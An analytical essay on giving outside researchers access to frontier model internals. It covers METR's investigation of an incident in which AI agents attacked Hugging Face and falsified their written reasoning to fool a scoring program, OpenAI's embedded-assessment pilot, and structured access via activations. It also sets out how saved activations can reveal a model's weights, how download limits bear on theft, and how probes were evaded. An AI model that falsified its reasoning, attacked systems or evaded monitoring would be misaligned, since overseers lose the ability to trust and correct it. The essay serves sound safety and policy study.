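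Henry, who quotes from METR's report, writes that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from a message board the agents had used. They had AI agents do much of the reading, though they rated those agents' judgement well below that of human researchers. The transcripts weren't fully reliable. The agents under investigation believed a scoring program would read them and had researched how to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

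METR couldn't query the main model in the incident, a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended for production. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't query it either. Henry searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none.

The activations from July were gone. Anyone with the model could have recomputed most of them from the saved text, but the investigators did not have the model. If the transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, running all 1,300 through a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 74 GPU-hours and cost roughly $220, plus some extra for attention over long texts. The investigators would still have had to find any falsified passages first, because recomputing from those would produce activations for the false text.

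### Embedded evaluators

Outside testing usually happens at the end of a model's development. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may recognise a test.

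In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the access an employee has, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not influence the company's decisions. In October, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

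On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of what the announcement offers each of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff |
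| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs and unwanted behaviour, studied through model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

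METR's terms let it sample text from checkpoints that nobody else outside can use, but they don't promise access to activations. Transluce may bring some of its own tools, but its terms don't mention activations either. Apollo will assess whether the reasoning behind any sabotage would be detectable. Activations would be useful evidence, since a model may not write down all its reasoning, but it's unclear from the description whether Apollo can read them from the checkpoints it receives.

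Transluce is unusually open about the limits of its six-week pilot with OpenAI, and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. But Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work.

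Critics found the terms too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). According to thezvi, three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, all closely involved with METR's report, called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

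Of the four, only Goodfire has the stated task of analysing the models' internal computations. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report on Goodfire's announcement, describes access to internal signals from training runs. Goodfire's researchers will use these signals to look for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

The findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish some of them. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying it, and Anthropic is an investor. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers. Goodfire therefore works more like a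 supplier than the other assessors do, though it has the clearest route to activations.

### The argument for structured access

Structured access could reach many more people than embedded evaluation, which is limited to a chosen few. It lets outsiders run experiments on a model through a controlled interface without a copy of the weights. Bucknall and Trager proposed such interfaces in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), after analysing which methods AI researchers use. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues surveyed the safety research that commercial APIs hinder. Bau presents NDIF as a working version of structured access that companies could eventually adopt for closed models.

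The case for doing so depends on four claims:

1. Results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones.
2. Open-weight models are imperfect substitutes for closed ones.
3. An interface can expose activations without giving away the weights.
4. The benefit is greater than the remaining risk.

### From small models to large ones

Researchers can't study long hacking tasks in a model too weak to carry them out, because it has no activations from doing so. Architecture also matters, because most of Kimi K3's layers lack the attention patterns found in Llama.

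On the other hand, many abilities that once required a very large model now appear in much smaller ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count studies of Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B as part of the solution, though both models were weaker than Llama 3.1 405B. Methods developed on small models can also carry over to larger ones even when the findings don't. For example, a university group can develop a better probe on an 8B model, and a laboratory can train the same kind of probe on its own model.

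However, methods that work on small models may not work on frontier models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting in complex environments over long chains of thought. This supports the concern but also weakens the case for access, because today's methods might reveal little even with full access to a frontier model. Goodfire is more optimistic and claims that most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters can now be understood. Henry points out that Goodfire's figures come from preliminary audits and that its only trillion-parameter example is hand-picked.

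Researchers can learn whether a given finding holds in larger models only by testing it on one. Large enough open-weight models now exist, so researchers can test many findings without using a closed model.

### Open models as substitutes

For general science, a fully open model is often better than restricted access to a closed one. Nobody has to approve the experiment, other groups can repeat it years later, and the training data may be available too. The developer of a closed model can withdraw the interface or replace the model behind it, which makes the published results impossible to check.

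Open models are much less useful for questions about a particular closed model. No open model can show whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face internally represented the attack as forbidden. Henry suggests a "sidecar", a smaller open-weight model that reads the same text as the original model while researchers capture the sidecar's activations. A sidecar can detect that a transcript is about stealing passwords, but because it receives only the text, it can't detect what the original model computed but never wrote.

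Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons, so an auditor who wants to know why Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in those 100 scenarios has to examine Sonnet 4.5 itself. The claim that open models are poor substitutes is therefore convincing for audits and incident investigations, but much less so for basic research.

### Activations without the weights

An interface doesn't hand over the weights directly, but activations can reveal them. At the end of a model, the scores $s$ are the output matrix $W_U$ times the final vector $h$:

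$$s = W_U\,h.$$

A user who saves both $h$ and all the scores for enough varied tokens can solve for $W_U$, apart from rounding error. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 tokens are enough. This requires no write access, unlike the method described earlier for extracting a query matrix. The same calculation works for any matrix whose input and output are both readable. Even without $h$, a large set of complete score vectors reveals the model's width, because the vectors vary in only 16,384 independent directions.

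Bau's main protection is a limit on how much data users can download. Legitimate experiments can run on the server and return very little data, so the host can set the limit very low. Stealing the weights would then take the combined allowance of all users for months or years, and a watchful host would notice the attempt.

The download limit has to apply to the whole service, not to each account. A thief could round the weights of Llama 3.1 405B to 4 bits on the server, leaving about 203 GB to download. That would take nearly seven months if all users together were limited to 1 GB a day, but only about four days if the limit were 1 GB per account and the thief had 50 accounts.

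But a shared limit of 1 GB a day leaves little for honest users. Each of 50 research groups would get 20 MB, enough for one layer's residual stream over about 600 tokens. Each group would have to train its probes on the server and download only the finished probes, which take 32 KB each.

A host can also choose which activations to offer. The residual stream after a single layer can't be used for the calculation above, because many nonlinear steps separate it from the model's input and output. It still reveals the model's width, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. A competitor could also train an imitation to match these activations. Download limits would slow this down, but a competitor can also train on ordinary outputs, which companies already sell.

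Activations also reveal text. Anyone with the embedding table can look up the token behind a vector captured before the first layer. Vectors from later layers still keep much of the content, so Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can describe a passage from one vector. Activations from customers' conversations therefore need the same protection as the conversations. A host can avoid the problem by running only the researchers' own prompts, on a copy of the model that no customer uses, but researchers then can't study what happened in real use.

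The host must also isolate the researchers' code, which NDIF's server software doesn't do securely on its own. Bau suggests that a neutral third party could run the service, so that the developer and the researchers don't have to trust each other with their secrets. That party would need the weights, though, which would give thieves another place to attack.

Working on site avoids many of these problems because the activations never leave the company's machines. GovAI argues that embedded assessments can combine deeper access with stronger security, and OpenAI supplies the computers for Transluce's visit. On-site work suits a few vetted people with a defined task. For hundreds of researchers trying out ideas, an interface is the only practical option, and it would have to return less than NDIF does for open models.

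### Benefit and risk

Developers' reasons for holding back are mostly about security and secrecy. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or protection of intellectual property, Mother Jones reports. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

The first objection is weak against reading activations at all, since tools such as Garçon and vLLM-Lens already do it. It is stronger against opening such a tool to outsiders, because someone has to build the isolation, check requests and answer questions. The other two objections are serious for write access and large downloads, but less so for a probe that returns one score.

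Write access carries a further risk, because a user who can steer a model away from refusing can get it to produce text that its developer trained it not to write. The host of a closed model can vet users, log requests and filter what leaves the server, none of which is possible with open weights. Bau cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make child sexual abuse material and that its developer could no longer recall.

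The evidence for the benefit comes mainly from the laboratories. Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 and its audits of later models show that activations can reveal something the text doesn't. Anthropic's staff did that work with access to training data and colleagues, so outsiders with a restricted interface might find less. But outsiders have no product to defend and can test claims that the company would prefer to leave untested.

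Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make access produce useful results. During METR's six days at OpenAI, for example, the investigators already had more text than they could read, and activations would have added thousands of numbers for every token. To use the activations, they would have needed more time or a probe trained beforehand.

The Hugging Face incident also suggests that companies could gain a lot from simpler measures. OpenAI concluded in its report that its existing system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Running that monitor would probably have helped more in this incident than opening the model's internals.

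But text monitoring depends on what the model writes, and these agents were trying to falsify their transcripts. Activation monitoring doesn't depend on the model's written account, though it can also be evaded. Bailey and colleagues reduced one probe's recall to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues for using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, useful as long as it fails in different cases from the others.

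On this evidence, the benefit most clearly outweighs the risk when researchers read a few layers of a closed model on their own prompts and all the analysis runs on the server. An auditor could use this access to check a company's claims about what its probes detect. The case for full read and write access is stronger when a small team works on site on a specific question. No one has yet shown that a public interface to a closed frontier model, with the freedom NDIF allows, would be secure or bring added benefit.

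### Legal duties

The 2026 commitments in the United States are voluntary. OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and a company could satisfy a promise of independent assessment without giving the assessors access to its models' activations.

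Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The wording is broad enough that it might cover activations. But the power belongs to the Commission, so a university group couldn't use it to demand access for its own research.
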